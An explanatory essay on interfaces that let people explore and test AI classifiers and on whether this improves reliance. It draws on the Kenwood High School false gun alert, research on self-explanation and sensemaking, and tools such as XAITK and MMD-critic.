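# Interfaces for exploring, comparing and testing AI classifiers: how users build mental models, and whether this improves reliance

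## What are these interfaces, and what are users trying to understand?

An AI classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a loan application, one of a fixed set of labels. People who work with one must often decide, case by case, whether to accept its label. Much of the research on helping them concerns software that adds an explanation to each label. Other researchers give users an interface for browsing the classifier's successes and errors, comparing similar cases side by side, or changing an input to see whether the label changes. The users then work out for themselves how the classifier behaves. The hardest question is whether people who have explored a classifier then follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

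On October 20, 2025, a student named Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School in Maryland, eating Doritos and waiting with friends for a ride home. The school's cameras feed Omnilert, a program that searches footage for firearms, and at 7:04 p.m. it issued an alert. Two district safety officials and a police representative looked at the images and cancelled the alert by 7:06, according to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The principal had opened the same alert but didn't notice the cancellation, and at 7:17 reported it to the school's police officer. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23. Four teenagers later sued, alleging that officers drew guns on them and handcuffed them, and that the software had put the probability of a firearm at 90 percent (Matthews, *What is Omnilalert?*, 2026).

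The principal's mistake had as much to do with text messages as with AI. The state's inspector general for education found that zooming in on the picture on a phone could hide the cancellation notice, The Baltimore Banner reported in November 2025. But the three reviewers had a label on the screen, reason to doubt it, and about two minutes to review it, as people who work with a classifier often do.

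### Labels, scores and errors

Omnilert is in effect a classifier with two labels, gun and no gun, though it also marks where in the frame the suspicious object is. Like many classifiers, it gives each label a confidence score, a measure of how strongly the model's calculation supports that label. Whoever runs Omnilert sets a threshold, and only scores above it lead to an alert. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), an account of research at the US Defense Department's research agency, gives the example of a classifier that labels a picture of a cat "cat" with a score of 0.93.

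The ground truth is what the input shows, in this case a bag of Doritos. Labelling it a gun is a false positive, and failing to flag a real gun is a false negative. A student hurt in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system missed the attacker's handgun. No court has established this. A lower threshold would catch more guns but also produce more false positives.

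A score of 90 percent does not mean that nine alerts in ten are right, because guns are very rare in school footage. In a hypothetical set of a million images, one shows a gun. A classifier that catches it but wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the other images is right 99.99 percent of the time, yet it produces about a hundred false alarms and only one true one. Baltimore County's record looks somewhat similar. Matthews reports the inspector general's finding that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. Some of the other alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the students' lawsuit goes too far in concluding that more than 99 percent were false positives.

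### Knowing how it works and knowing where it fails

A mental model is a person's idea of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. It does not have to involve computer science. For example, a user might think that a gun detector goes off when someone holds something shiny at hip height, and this mental model is useful if it is true.

The inspector general traced the Kenwood alert to the student's hand movement, "including its position and angle", while a company spokesperson pointed to the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. Both may have contributed, but the two explanations lead to different predictions. If the hand mattered, a phone held the same way should set off the alarm, and if the lighting mattered, the same bag in the shade should not. Someone has to find or create other images to test these predictions, because studying the original for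 longer won't settle the question.

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is overreliance, and rejecting it when it is right is underreliance. A guard who has dismissed fifty false alarms and then dismisses a correct alert about a real gun has underrelied. Reliance is a behavior and trust is an attitude, and more trust is not always an improvement. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, count justified mistrust as just as good a result of an explanation as justified trust, because users have to learn which tasks to leave to the machine and which to do themselves. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users*, describe people at work as always holding some mixture of justified and unjustified trust and mistrust, so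 their trust does not settle permanently at a correct level. One bizarre error, such as mistaking a turtle for a rifle, can make them stop relying on the AI altogether.

Users don't always need a good mental model of a classifier to rely on it appropriately. The Kenwood reviewers could look at the picture and judge that it showed no threat. A mental model matters most when users can't judge the answer from the input, as with a blurred frame or a loan application whose outcome nobody will know for years. In those cases, the user's best evidence may be a sense of whether the classifier tends to get this kind of case wrong.

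That sense is different from knowing how the classifier works. An engineer who can describe every layer of a neural network may still be surprised by the Doritos mistake, while a security guard who has never heard of a neural network but has reviewed two hundred alerts might have anticipated it. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023), from Hoffman's research group, makes the same distinction in saying that understanding the mechanism may or may not be enough for a user who needs to know when the system will make mistakes. Researchers commonly sort explanations into global ones, about how the system works in general, and local ones, about why it gave a particular output. The group finds that these overlap. When people explain complex systems to each other, they illustrate the general account with instances and treat instances as clues to the general account. A user could have both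 kinds of explanation and still not know where the classifier makes errors.

### Two ways of helping the user

The more common way to help users is to present a finished explanation. For images, this is often a heat map, which colours the regions that mattered most to the label. Mueller and colleagues describe one method of making it, which is to cover part of the image and run the classifier again. If covering a hand, for example, changes the output a great deal, the hand was critical, and the map shows it in a strong colour. For tabular data such as loan applications, a list of feature weights serves a similar purpose by giving a number for each feature, such as income or existing debt.

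A heat map of the Kenwood image would probably have highlighted the student's hand and the bag, but it would not have shown whether a phone or a wallet would have had the same effect. For this reason, *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* classes such displays as only hints. According to the paper, feature weights alone do little to help people understand an object recognition system, but they become useful alongside examples of what the system got right and wrong.

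The other way is to let users investigate for themselves. An interface might show a gallery of past false alarms, or set the image in question beside another that resembles it or differs from it in an informative way. It might also let the user erase or darken the bag and see whether the label changes. This follows the logic of a scientific experiment. As Mueller and colleagues put it, if only one thing varies and the result differs, that one thing caused the difference.

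By that standard, a heat map made by covering up regions is already a report of many small experiments. The method's designer chose those experiments in advance to test which regions affect the classifier's output, and the user sees only the combined answer. A user who wonders about the lighting, or about phones, needs to run a different experiment. But the user then has to think of the question, and it may not be a good one.

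Hoffman and colleagues, who favour exploration, also warn that contrasts may help only people who already have an idea of the system's typical behaviour. Someone who doesn't yet know how the system behaves when it works can learn little from seeing it fail, and a run of unexplained failures may leave that person frustrated and distrustful. They also concede that some users don't care how the system works and want to get on with the job. An exploratory interface takes more effort to use than a heat map, and these users may put less effort into it.

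### DARPA's chain and the charge of "spoon feeding"

Much of the argument over these two approaches goes back to the Explainable AI programme, which the defence research agency DARPA launched in May 2017. Eleven teams built systems that could explain themselves to users, and another team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition and its partners, studied the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha list the questions that a user should be able to answer, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" Their example of a future explainable classifier gives reasons for the label "cat", namely that it has fur, whiskers and claws. Those reasons answer the first question but not the second, because they do not tell the user how the classifier would label a fox or a cat with no fur.

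Early in the programme, researchers worked with a simple chain in which the system generates an explanation, the user receives it and then understands it, and performance improves. The psychology team used this chain to show developers what they needed to measure at each stage, such as whether users found an explanation satisfying and whether they had understood it.

Hoffman, Klein, Mueller and their colleagues later called this the "spoon feeding" model, partly criticising a diagram of their own. They object that it leaves out what users do. Whatever material people receive, they keep trying to make sense of the system. They fit what they observe to a tentative account and revise the account when it doesn't fit, which psychologists call sensemaking. Because the model goes straight from delivering material to understanding, it gives designers no reason to support sensemaking. In Hoffman and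 colleagues' replacement model, the user's own explaining and the joint performance of the user and AI form a loop. Working with the system changes what the user believes about it, which in turn changes how the user works with it.

The criticism fits the diagram but is somewhat unfair to the programme, since Gunning and Aha were already writing in 2019 that users must explore how a system decides and performs, especially in boundary cases, where a small change to the input can change the result. Problems arose when developers mistook a list of things to measure for a theory of how people learn.

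The programme's own results also suggest that a user's liking for an explanation is not good evidence that it works. Its studies involved about 12,700 participants, about 10,800 of whom took part without supervision on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 set of slides by Turek, reports that users preferred systems that gave explanations to systems that gave only decisions. However, explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough for help to matter, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. The slides pool many tasks and kinds of AI, so they cannot show how large these effects were for any one classifier.

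### Whose explanation is a "self-explanation"?

The term "self-explanation" has two nearly opposite meanings. In research on learning, it means an explanation that learners work out for themselves, as when a student reasons out why each step in a solved physics problem follows. In AI, it can also mean a system's account of its own output. DARPA's definition of explainable AI, "systems that can explain their rationale to a human user", fits the second meaning.

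Even specialists can easily confuse the two senses of "self-explanation". Hoffman's group devised the Explanation Scorecard, which ranks different kinds of explanation by how well they support the user's own reasoning. But an early report on it was titled *Scorecard for self-explaining capabilities of AI Systems*, which could suggest that the AI does the explaining. The learner's sense is the one that matters for interfaces that let people explore a classifier, and the other is better called machine-generated explanation.

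People also explain a system to themselves, as learners do, when it wasn't designed to encourage this. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for DARPA, point out that experiments on AI explanations tacitly leave participants to do this self-explanation. A person who looks at a heat map, for example, still has to decide what the bright patch means. So every comparison between the two approaches is between giving users more material for self-explanation and giving them less.

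### Developers, domain experts and lay users

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police, and none of them could change the software. This is the clearest difference between users and developers. Developers study a classifier's errors in order to repair it, and they can use technical detail, such as a fragment of code or a cryptic decision tree, that may explain nothing to a school principal. According to *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, explainable AI research has tended to serve developers first and to assume that explanations that satisfy computer scientists will work for everyone.

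Domain experts know the subject matter, whether or not they know anything about AI. A radiologist can often tell from the scan that a label is wrong, and can guess which features might have misled the classifier. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that experts may want less detail in an explanation because they can fill in the causal links themselves, while people without that background may need more. Lay users know neither the subject nor AI. They may have to learn what the categories look like while learning how the classifier handles them, so if they misjudge a case, it is hard to tell whether they misunderstood the categories or the classifier.

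One job can need several of these perspectives. Turek distinguishes between the AI experts who design and debug a system, the subject experts who test it, the people who use it (soldiers, lawyers or doctors), and the regulators who must decide whether its decisions are defensible. Hoffman and colleagues add that people who train others to use the system need to know how it misleads as much as how it works.

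These differences limit what an experiment can show. Researchers can cheaply recruit volunteers online to sort pictures of birds with the help of a classifier. Hoffman and colleagues accept simplified tasks with non-experts as an early check, but they doubt that the findings will carry over to real work, where users may know far more about the subject than the volunteers and have other things to do.

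## Why might working out an explanation teach more than being given one?

The idea that people learn more from an explanation they work out themselves comes from research on students, not on users of AI. In 1989, the psychologist Michelene Chi and four colleagues gave eight college students part of an introductory physics textbook and asked them to say what they understood as they read three worked examples. Worked examples list the steps of a solution but often leave out the reasons for them. For instance, an example might treat a knot as "the body", the object whose forces the student must add up, and leave the student to work out why.

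The students then tried the problems at the end of the chapter. The four who did best averaged 82 percent and had produced 15.3 explanations per example, compared with 46 percent and 2.8 for the other four. Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) call this the self-explanation effect in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*. A remark counted as a self-explanation only if it added something that wasn't in the text, so paraphrasing a step didn't count.

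The gap is wide, but it doesn't show that explaining caused the better scores. Nobody told the good solvers to explain more. They may have done so because they already understood more, or because they were students who would have done well anyway.

### Asking pupils to explain

The 1994 study dealt with this problem by asking pupils for explanations. Chi's team gave 24 eighth-grade pupils a 101-sentence passage about the human circulatory system. Fourteen had to explain each sentence after reading it, and the other ten read the passage twice. Scores rose by 32 percentage points among the pupils who explained and by 22 among those who reread. On the harder questions, which required combining the text with prior knowledge, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points.

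The researchers also reconstructed each pupil's mental model from what they said and drew about the path of the blood. Half the pupils started with a single loop, in which blood goes from the heart to the body and back. The correct model has two loops, because blood returns from the lungs to the heart before it goes to the rest of the body. Eight of the 14 prompted pupils ended with the most accurate two-loop model, compared with two of the nine pupils in the other group who did not start with it.

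A sample this small can show that an effect is plausible, but it can't show precisely how large the effect is. The difference in test gains was statistically significant. The difference in mental models is weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The prompted pupils also studied for longer, averaging 2 hours and 5 minutes compared with 1 hour and 6 minutes for the others. At 22 points in the passage, the experimenter also asked the prompted pupils what a part of the system was for, and many of the harder test questions depended on knowing that. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the extra hour or from the hints about what mattered.

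About a quarter of the pupils' explanations were wrong, but this did not seem to hurt their learning. Chi and colleagues suggest that this is because the pupils kept finding corrections in the text as they read. One boy believed that blood went straight from the lungs to the body, then read that it returns to the heart and immediately revised his explanation. A person exploring a classifier has no such text, so they can discover that a guess is wrong only if someone finds another case that shows it.

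### What the later experiments add

In 2018, Kiran Bisra and four colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled 69 comparisons from earlier experiments, with 5,917 learners in all. Each compared learners who were prompted or told to explain material to themselves with learners who were not. The average effect was 0.55 standard deviations, so a typical prompted learner scored higher than about 71 percent of the comparison group. The full results are in Bisra (2020), *Inducing self-explanation*.

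That average combines two kinds of comparison. The effect was 0.67 in the 41 studies where the comparison group got no additional explanation, and 0.35 in the six studies where it got a ready-made explanation of the same material. So some of the benefit seems to come from having an explanation, whoever produced it.

Some researchers have suggested that self-explanation works only because it adds content that the lesson left out, and that a teacher could add the same content just as well. Hausmann and VanLehn call this the coverage hypothesis. The result of 0.35 counts against it, but that result comes from only six studies with 573 learners, and individual experiments disagree. Bisra cites one by de Koning and colleagues in which learners drew better inferences after receiving an explanation than after producing one. In another, by Cho and Jonassen, the two methods worked equally well, and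 students did better still when they compared their own explanation with one supplied to them. An interface could copy this by asking users for a guess about the classifier before showing them an expert's explanation.

Unequal time on task is also a problem here, as it was in 1994. Most of the studies didn't report whether one group took longer. The effect was 0.72 in the 16 studies where the self-explainers took longer and 0.41 in the five where both groups took equally long. These estimates are too imprecise to show that the extra time caused the larger effect, but 0.41 is the fairer one for a busy user who could use that time for something else.

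It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found small to moderate gains on tests given straight after the lesson, but much more limited evidence that the gains last or appear in ordinary classrooms. The immediate gains were larger when learners had help producing good explanations.

### How a guess about a classifier changes

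Students who explain a textbook can assume that the book is right and that its subject has principles to find. Someone studying a classifier has only inputs and labels, and has to decide which details of an input matter. The data-frame theory describes how people do this. Klein, Moon and Hoffman introduced it in 2006, according to Gary Klein's *Data-Frame Theory*, a short online summary. A frame is a person's starting account, however rough, and the data are the observations they try to fit to it. According to *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*, one of the original papers, people use the frame to decide what counts as data, and they change the frame as they acquire data.

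Suppose a guard looking at the Kenwood image starts with the frame that the detector responds to the outline of a gun, and so studies the edges of the bag. The position of the student's hand and the light on the foil are just as visible, but the guard doesn't yet treat them as data.

The bag's outline turns out not to look much like a gun. The guard can respond to this anomaly in several ways. One is to defend the frame by deciding that the picture was blurred and that any detector would get it wrong. Klein and Crandall, who studied how people notice that something is going wrong, call this explaining the anomaly away. The guard could also revise the frame by supposing that the detector does look for outlines, but so loosely that a crumpled bag passes for a gun from some angles.

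The third possibility is to change frames. The guard might drop the idea of outlines and suppose that the detector responds to how people hold their arm when they point a gun. The hand, which the guard had ignored, is now the main evidence. The guard has a reason to check how many old alerts show an outstretched arm, and to wonder whether people holding umbrellas or phones would also trigger the detector. Any of these could produce a new anomaly and start the process again.

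Defending a frame is often sensible. One strange error in many thousands of images is a poor reason to give up an account that otherwise works, and some pictures are blurred. If blur caused the error, a sharp picture of the same bag would not set off the alarm, but a guard who has already explained the error away has little reason to check.

Experts and novices seem to build, question, elaborate and replace frames in the same ways, as a contributor to Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake*, an online discussion of the theory, points out. Experts differ in starting with better frames. Phillips, a researcher at Klein's firm, attributes an improvement in a study of ambushes to a richer, though still fragmentary, mental model of how an ambush works. This fits the earlier point that someone who has never seen a classifier behave normally learns little from its failures.

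The theory grew out of such studies and out of incidents in navigation, nursing and naval operations. In *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking*, Attfield, Fields and Baber call it popular and useful, though they want to extend it. Cabrera and colleagues have since described data scientists' work on model errors as sensemaking too. But the theory describes what people do when they are puzzled, and doesn't predict that any particular interface will leave them with a more accurate account.

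### Why an error can settle what successes leave open

Some cases are much better than others at exposing a wrong guess. Suppose the guard believes that the detector recognises guns roughly as a person would, and looks through a hundred correct alerts. They all show a gun, so they all fit this belief. But people who hold guns also tend to stretch out an arm, so the alerts fit the guess that the detector responds to outstretched arms equally well. When a label is correct, knowing what is in the picture is enough to predict it. The guard therefore can't tell from correct alerts whether the detector recognises guns or something that usually accompanies them.

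When someone weighs two guesses, a new observation should multiply the odds between them by the ratio of its probabilities under each guess. If an alert on a real gun has a probability of 0.9 under both guesses, the ratio is 1, and even a hundred such alerts leave the odds unchanged. But an alert on a student holding out a bag of crisps might be very unlikely under the first guess, say 0.01, and have a probability of 0.2 under the guess about arms. A single false alarm then shifts the odds by a factor of 20 towards the guess about arms.

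The false alarm still doesn't prove that guess, since the lighting at Kenwood could also explain it. Only comparison cases, such as the same bag in the shade, could distinguish the two explanations.

A correct label can also help a user reject a wrong explanation. If a student holds a shiny phone at hip height and the detector correctly stays quiet, that counts against the guess that it goes off at shiny things at hip height. A case is informative when the user's competing guesses imply different labels for it. Errors often meet this condition because they are cases where the user's assumption that the classifier sees what they see fails. A well-chosen contrast also meets it, because it is designed to separate the guesses.

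### The Explanation Scorecard

Hoffman's group used similar reasoning to rank explanations in its Explanation Scorecard. A system that offers nothing, leaving the user to guess, falls below the lowest level. The table lists the seven levels from *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, with invented examples for a gun detector.

| Level | What the user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | The parts of the input that the AI used | A heat map over the hand and the bag |
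| 2. Instances of success | Cases it got right | Past alerts that showed real guns |
| 3. Instances of failure | Cases it got wrong, often beside successes | The bag of Doritos next to a real gun |
| 4. AI reasoning | The rules by which it decides | "Flag a dark object in an outstretched hand" |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | The reasons for its errors | A note that glare can make a bag fit that rule |
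| 6. Exploration | Contrasts that show what would change the label | The same picture with the bag darkened or erased |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | A way to correct the AI, which then improves its model and its explanations | The user marks the hand as irrelevant, and the detector adjusts |

The paper treats failures as more useful than successes because failures let users disconfirm a hypothesis. A user can form several hypotheses about the AI's rule from a heat map or a set of correct cases, but has no way to eliminate any of them. Such displays may also make people trust the system more without good reason. They could contribute to the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a system better than they can show. Failures are "cautionary tales" that help users match their trust to what the system can do.

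Exploration ranks near the top because users can create conditions for success and failure themselves and predict the result before they see it. This is most useful in boundary cases. White and Garcez argued in 2021 that counterfactuals (changed inputs that receive a different label) have no explanatory value. Hoffman's group replies that this would be true only if explaining ended when the user received the explanation. They consider counterfactuals useful because they show users that there is more to explore and how to explore it.

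The order of the levels comes from theory. To try out the Scorecard, three of its authors scored 34 systems from articles published during DARPA's programme. Two of them agreed on only about half the systems at first, and all three reached full agreement after several rounds of discussion and changes to the definitions. This shows that trained raters can learn to apply the scale consistently, but nobody measured whether users of level 6 systems understood them better than users of level 2 systems did.

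A system's level can also correspond only loosely to what its users do. One system that reached level 6 changes a toad into a frog by altering features such as the bumpiness of its skin. The system chooses these contrasts, so a person could look at them as passively as at a heat map. A tool for surgeons by Cheng and colleagues, which has a "what-if" function, also reached level 6, although the raters noted that users learn little about how changing a feature affects the predicted outcome.

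Research on self-explanation raises a further doubt about the order of the Scorecard's levels. At level 5, the system tells users why it made its errors, while at level 3 it only shows them the errors. If people learn more by working out the reason themselves, some might learn more at level 3. Others would never find the reason and would need to be told. The Scorecard assumes that more support for sensemaking leads to a better mental model, but for these two levels that could depend on the user.

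### When explaining makes people overgeneralise

Working out an explanation can also make learning worse. Williams and Lombrozo argued in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* that explaining leads people to look for a pattern that unifies what they have seen. This would help when such a pattern exists. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder then tested what happens when the pattern has exceptions in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013).

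In their first experiment, 240 students and other members of the University of California, Berkeley community had to learn which of ten imaginary vehicles were called "Dax" and which "Kez". Each description included a colour that no other vehicle had, and a feature that suited either a cold or a hot climate, such as heavy insulation or use on safaris. For some participants, climate predicted the name every time. For others, it was wrong for two of the ten vehicles, so they could get a perfect score only by remembering the colours. After each answer, participants saw the correct name and then either explained why the vehicle might belong to that category or said what they were thinking.

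When the pattern was reliable, the explainers learned slightly faster than those who only thought aloud, but the difference could have been chance. When it had exceptions, 52 percent of the explainers never classified all ten vehicles correctly within the 15 rounds, compared with 25 percent of those who only thought aloud. The explainers remembered the climate features better and the colours worse.

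In the second experiment, 164 participants saw descriptions of ten individuals and had to say how often each gave to charity. This time the comparison group expected to explain the behaviour later, so both groups had reason to think an explanation existed. As in the first experiment, explaining increased errors only when the patterns had exceptions. The extra errors were concentrated on the exceptions, and the gap remained in the fifth and last round, after participants had repeatedly seen the correct answers.

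This matters for classifiers because their errors can be irregular. Suppose an image classifier makes most of its errors on dark photographs, and the rest on bright photographs that have nothing obvious in common. A user who works out that it fails on dark photographs has learned something true and useful, but may then trust it too much on bright ones, and may explain away its errors there, as one would expect from the data-frame theory.

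The experiments probably exaggerate the harm of ignoring exceptions to a rule. Their participants could do perfectly by memorising ten colours, but nobody can memorise every photograph a classifier will see, so users have to generalise. Williams and colleagues accept that ignoring exceptions sometimes helps, since a few noisy cases can draw people away from a mostly reliable pattern. This is a reason for an interface to show how often a proposed rule fails as well as examples that fit it, for instance by telling users that the rule about darkness covers 80 percent of the errors but not the other 20 percent.

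### An explanation without an answer

Most of this research concerns people who are trying to learn, but users of a classifier usually want to get a decision right, and any learning is a by-product. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, studied whether this incidental learning happens at all. Online participants saw pairs of meals and picked the one with more of a given nutrient, such as fat or fibre. They had help from a "Meal Assistant", which was a simulation, not a trained model. Its advice was always correct, although participants had read that it was right most of the time.

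Each nutritional fact came up in three questions. The first measured what people already knew, the second came with AI help, and the third measured what they had learned. The researchers calculated learning as the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved, so 0 means no progress and 1 means a perfect score on the last question. For comparison, participants got no AI help with some facts and were told only whether their answer was right.

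| What participants saw | Participants | Learning with the AI's help | Learning with only "right" or "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation together | 251 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Both, after making a first choice | 268 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help led to better choices at the time, but only the explanation without a recommendation produced clearly more learning than the simple feedback. A second run of that experiment, with 270 or 300 people (the paper gives both figures), had the same result.

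The explanation was a short fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. People who also saw the recommended meal could choose it without reading the fact. Those who saw only the fact had to find the avocado and work out what it meant for the choice. This asked less of them than of Chi's pupils, who had to produce the explanation themselves. It suggests that an interface can supply an explanation and still prompt people to think, if it leaves the last step to them. Asking people to make a first choice before seeing the answer was not enough, perhaps because they then simply accepted or rejected the advice.

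The layout may account for part of the difference, because green arrows pointed to the explanation in the explanation-only version and to the recommended meal in the others. The last question came within minutes of the help, so the study does not show whether the learning lasted. People who enjoy demanding thought learned more from the explanation alone (0.39) than people who enjoy it less (0.26), so designs that rely on effort may be least helpful to users who prefer to avoid it.

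Above all, the participants learned about nutrition. Gajos and Mamykina did not ask them to predict the Meal Assistant's advice or say where it might go wrong. Knowing more about food could help someone notice a bad recommendation from a real system, much as the Kenwood reviewers could see that there was no gun. But the Meal Assistant never made a mistake, so the experiments couldn't test whether participants would notice one.

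## How do interfaces help users find and compare telling cases?

To check a guess about a classifier, a user needs cases that could prove the guess wrong. These can be hard to find among thousands of images, most of which the classifier labels correctly. *What Did My AI Learn?* (Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) describes four stages in which data scientists form and check such guesses. They first collect inputs along with the model's outputs, often starting with an instance that surprises them. They then sort the instances into groups, form hypotheses about how the model behaves, and assess those hypotheses against further instances.

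Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, watched six researchers look for errors in a classifier that labels text as positive or negative. One of them found that it labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and guessed that it would mislabel any sentence with a happy first half and an unhappy second half. Another guessed something similar after seeing the classifier mislabel a sentence about an employee who tries hard but is always late. One way to test the guess would be to reverse the halves. "I wasn't invited, but my best friend got married" should be labelled negative if the classifier follows the first half, but positive if it just gives a lot of weight to words like "married".

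People sometimes start with ready-made topics rather than a surprise. In a second study, Rastogi and colleagues gave six people at a technology company half an hour with AdaTest++, a tool in which a language model suggests test cases. The tool displays the user's groups as a tree, with the number of right and wrong outputs in each. Three of the six tested Microsoft's Azure sentiment classifier, starting with 13 ready-made topics such as age and ability. They saved about 28 errors each on average, but did little open exploration because the topics already showed them where to look. Ready-made topics save time, but may make people less likely to notice an error that fits none of them. The researchers analysed only the first three stages, so the study provides little evidence about how well people check their hypotheses.

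Cabrera and colleagues built AIFinnity, a system for exploring models that work with images and text, around all four stages. Ten data scientists thought aloud as they used it to pick an image captioning model. The workflow matched how they thought about the problem, and they found and checked a variety of model behaviours. But the study had no comparison group, so they might have found as much with a plain folder of images. The participants were also specialists, and the model they tested wrote descriptions instead of choosing labels as a classifier does.

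*Designing for Friction* (Mohammadzadeh, 2026) illustrates the grouping stage in a related tool. The user drags images and their captions onto a large canvas as cards, puts similar ones together and adds sticky notes with observations and questions. The notes record how the user's interpretation changes. The study's only user was its author, who found the process slow and sometimes irritating, but also more absorbing than accepting the first caption.

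### Searching by scores and errors

The *XAI Discovery Platform* is an interface for the first two stages. It is part of the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK), a collection of software from DARPA's programme. The platform lets developers explore an image classifier's strengths and consistent errors, so that they can see what needs explaining and compare their ideas about it. It does not provide explanations itself.

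For each image, the platform needs the true label and the classifier's ten highest-ranked labels, with or without their scores. It does not need access to the model's internals, so it works with any image classifier that can supply such a list. One demonstration uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with only ten labels, so the list covers all of them. The other uses photographs of roughly 50 kinds of aircraft, so each list omits about 40 labels.

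Users can search for an error pattern, such as 4s that the classifier labelled 9, or for images with similar scores. Here are three invented examples of digits, whose scores for the other seven labels are all zero.

| Image | True digit | Score for 4 | Score for 7 | Score for 9 | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 9 (wrong) |
| B | 9 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 9 (right) |
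| C | 4 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 4 (right) |

XAITK's overview does not specify a formula for similarity, but a common choice is straight-line distance. To calculate it, subtract one image's scores from the other's, square the differences, add them up and take the square root:

- A to B: √(0.05² + 0² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.07
- A to C: √(0.55² + 0.05² + 0.50²) ≈ 0.74
- B to C: √(0.60² + 0.05² + 0.55²) ≈ 0.82

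A search for images similar to A would therefore put B beside it and C far down the list. The user sees a 4 and a 9 that the classifier scores almost identically, and can look for what they share, perhaps a closed top. A search for true 4s would bring up both A and C, and the user can look for how they differ. If C has an open top, both comparisons fit the guess that the classifier tells 4s from 9s by the gap at the top. The user can also search for evidence against the guess, such as a closed 4 that the classifier labels correctly or an open 4 that it labels 9.

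If the classifier gives only the order of the labels, A and B look identical, since both have 9 first, 4 second and 7 third. An image with a score of 0.98 for 9 could also have this order, so the user couldn't tell a confident mistake from a close call.

The developers have tested the platform on sets of 2,000 to 5,000 images and say that users may need to sample from larger ones. A sample can miss rare errors. If an error affects one image in 10,000, a random sample of 5,000 from a very large collection has about a 61 percent chance of containing no example of it. The overview reports no user study, so it offers no evidence that searching this way gives people better mental models.

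### Neighbours, and what a flat map distorts

Two images can get the same scores for different reasons. A smudged 4 and a neat 4 with a closed top might both score 0.55 for 9, and a search by score would treat them as equivalent. Their embeddings can often separate them. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input within a model, and inputs the model treats alike have embeddings that are close together. In a neural network, the embedding usually comes from a late layer, just before the scores are calculated. ResNet-18, a small and widely used image network, produces 512 numbers at that point.

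The distance formula is the same as before, with 512 differences to square instead of ten. An image's nearest neighbours are the images at the smallest distances from it. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) describes a method that uses them to explain a digit classifier's label. The method takes the features the network relied on, weights them by importance, and shows the closest examples from the dataset beside the image.

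Neighbours help only if the user can see what they have in common. Nearly everyone is an expert at reading digits, as the paper points out, but an experienced medical consultant finds the critical features of an MRI scan more readily than a student doctor. A student who sees three neighbouring scans may notice only that they are all grey. The source of the embedding also matters. If it comes from another network, the neighbours are images that network represents similarly, and the classifier under study may group them differently.

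To let users browse thousands of images at once, many interfaces show each image's embedding as a dot on a flat map. The map can't preserve all the distances between embeddings, because at most three points on a flat surface can be equally far from each other. For example, if four images are all one unit apart and the map puts them at the corners of a square with one-unit sides, the diagonals are 1.41 units long. Two pairs now look less alike than the others, although the embeddings in every pair are equally far apart. In 512 dimensions, as many as 513 images can be equally far apart, so the distortion can be much worse.

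Popular mapping methods such as t-SNE and UMAP are designed mainly to keep close neighbours together, so the model often treats images in a tight clump alike. But the size of a clump and its distance from other clumps may mean very little, and rerunning the method with different settings can change both. Some interfaces let users generate an in-between image to put in a blank area of the map, but a blank area doesn't necessarily mean that the model has never seen that kind of image. A safer design uses the map only for browsing and calculates each image's neighbours from the full embedding.

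### Typical cases and the ones they leave out

A map of 5,000 dots still doesn't tell the user which ones to open first. In 2016, Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo proposed a method called MMD-critic, which picks out two kinds of case. Prototypes are typical of the data, and criticisms are cases that the prototypes represent badly. The method looks for the set of prototypes, *S*, with the highest value of:

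*J*(*S*) = 2 × (average similarity between the prototypes and all the data) − (average similarity among the prototypes)

The first term rewards prototypes that resemble many images. The second penalises prototypes that resemble each other, since a near-duplicate adds little. The average in the second term includes each prototype's similarity to itself.

Suppose a collection has twenty handwritten 7s. Nine are plain, nine have a bar through the stem, and two have a curl at the top. To keep the arithmetic simple, two 7s of the same style have a similarity of 1 and two of different styles have a similarity of 0. A plain 7 then has an average similarity of 0.45 to the whole collection, a barred one also 0.45, and a curled one 0.10. With room for two prototypes, the main options are:

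- two plain 7s: 2 × 0.45 − 1 = −0.10
- one plain and one curled: 2 × 0.275 − 0.5 = 0.05
- one plain and one barred: 2 × 0.45 − 0.5 = 0.40

The last pair has the highest *J*. In practice, trying every possible set would take too long, so the method adds one prototype at a time, choosing whichever raises *J* most.

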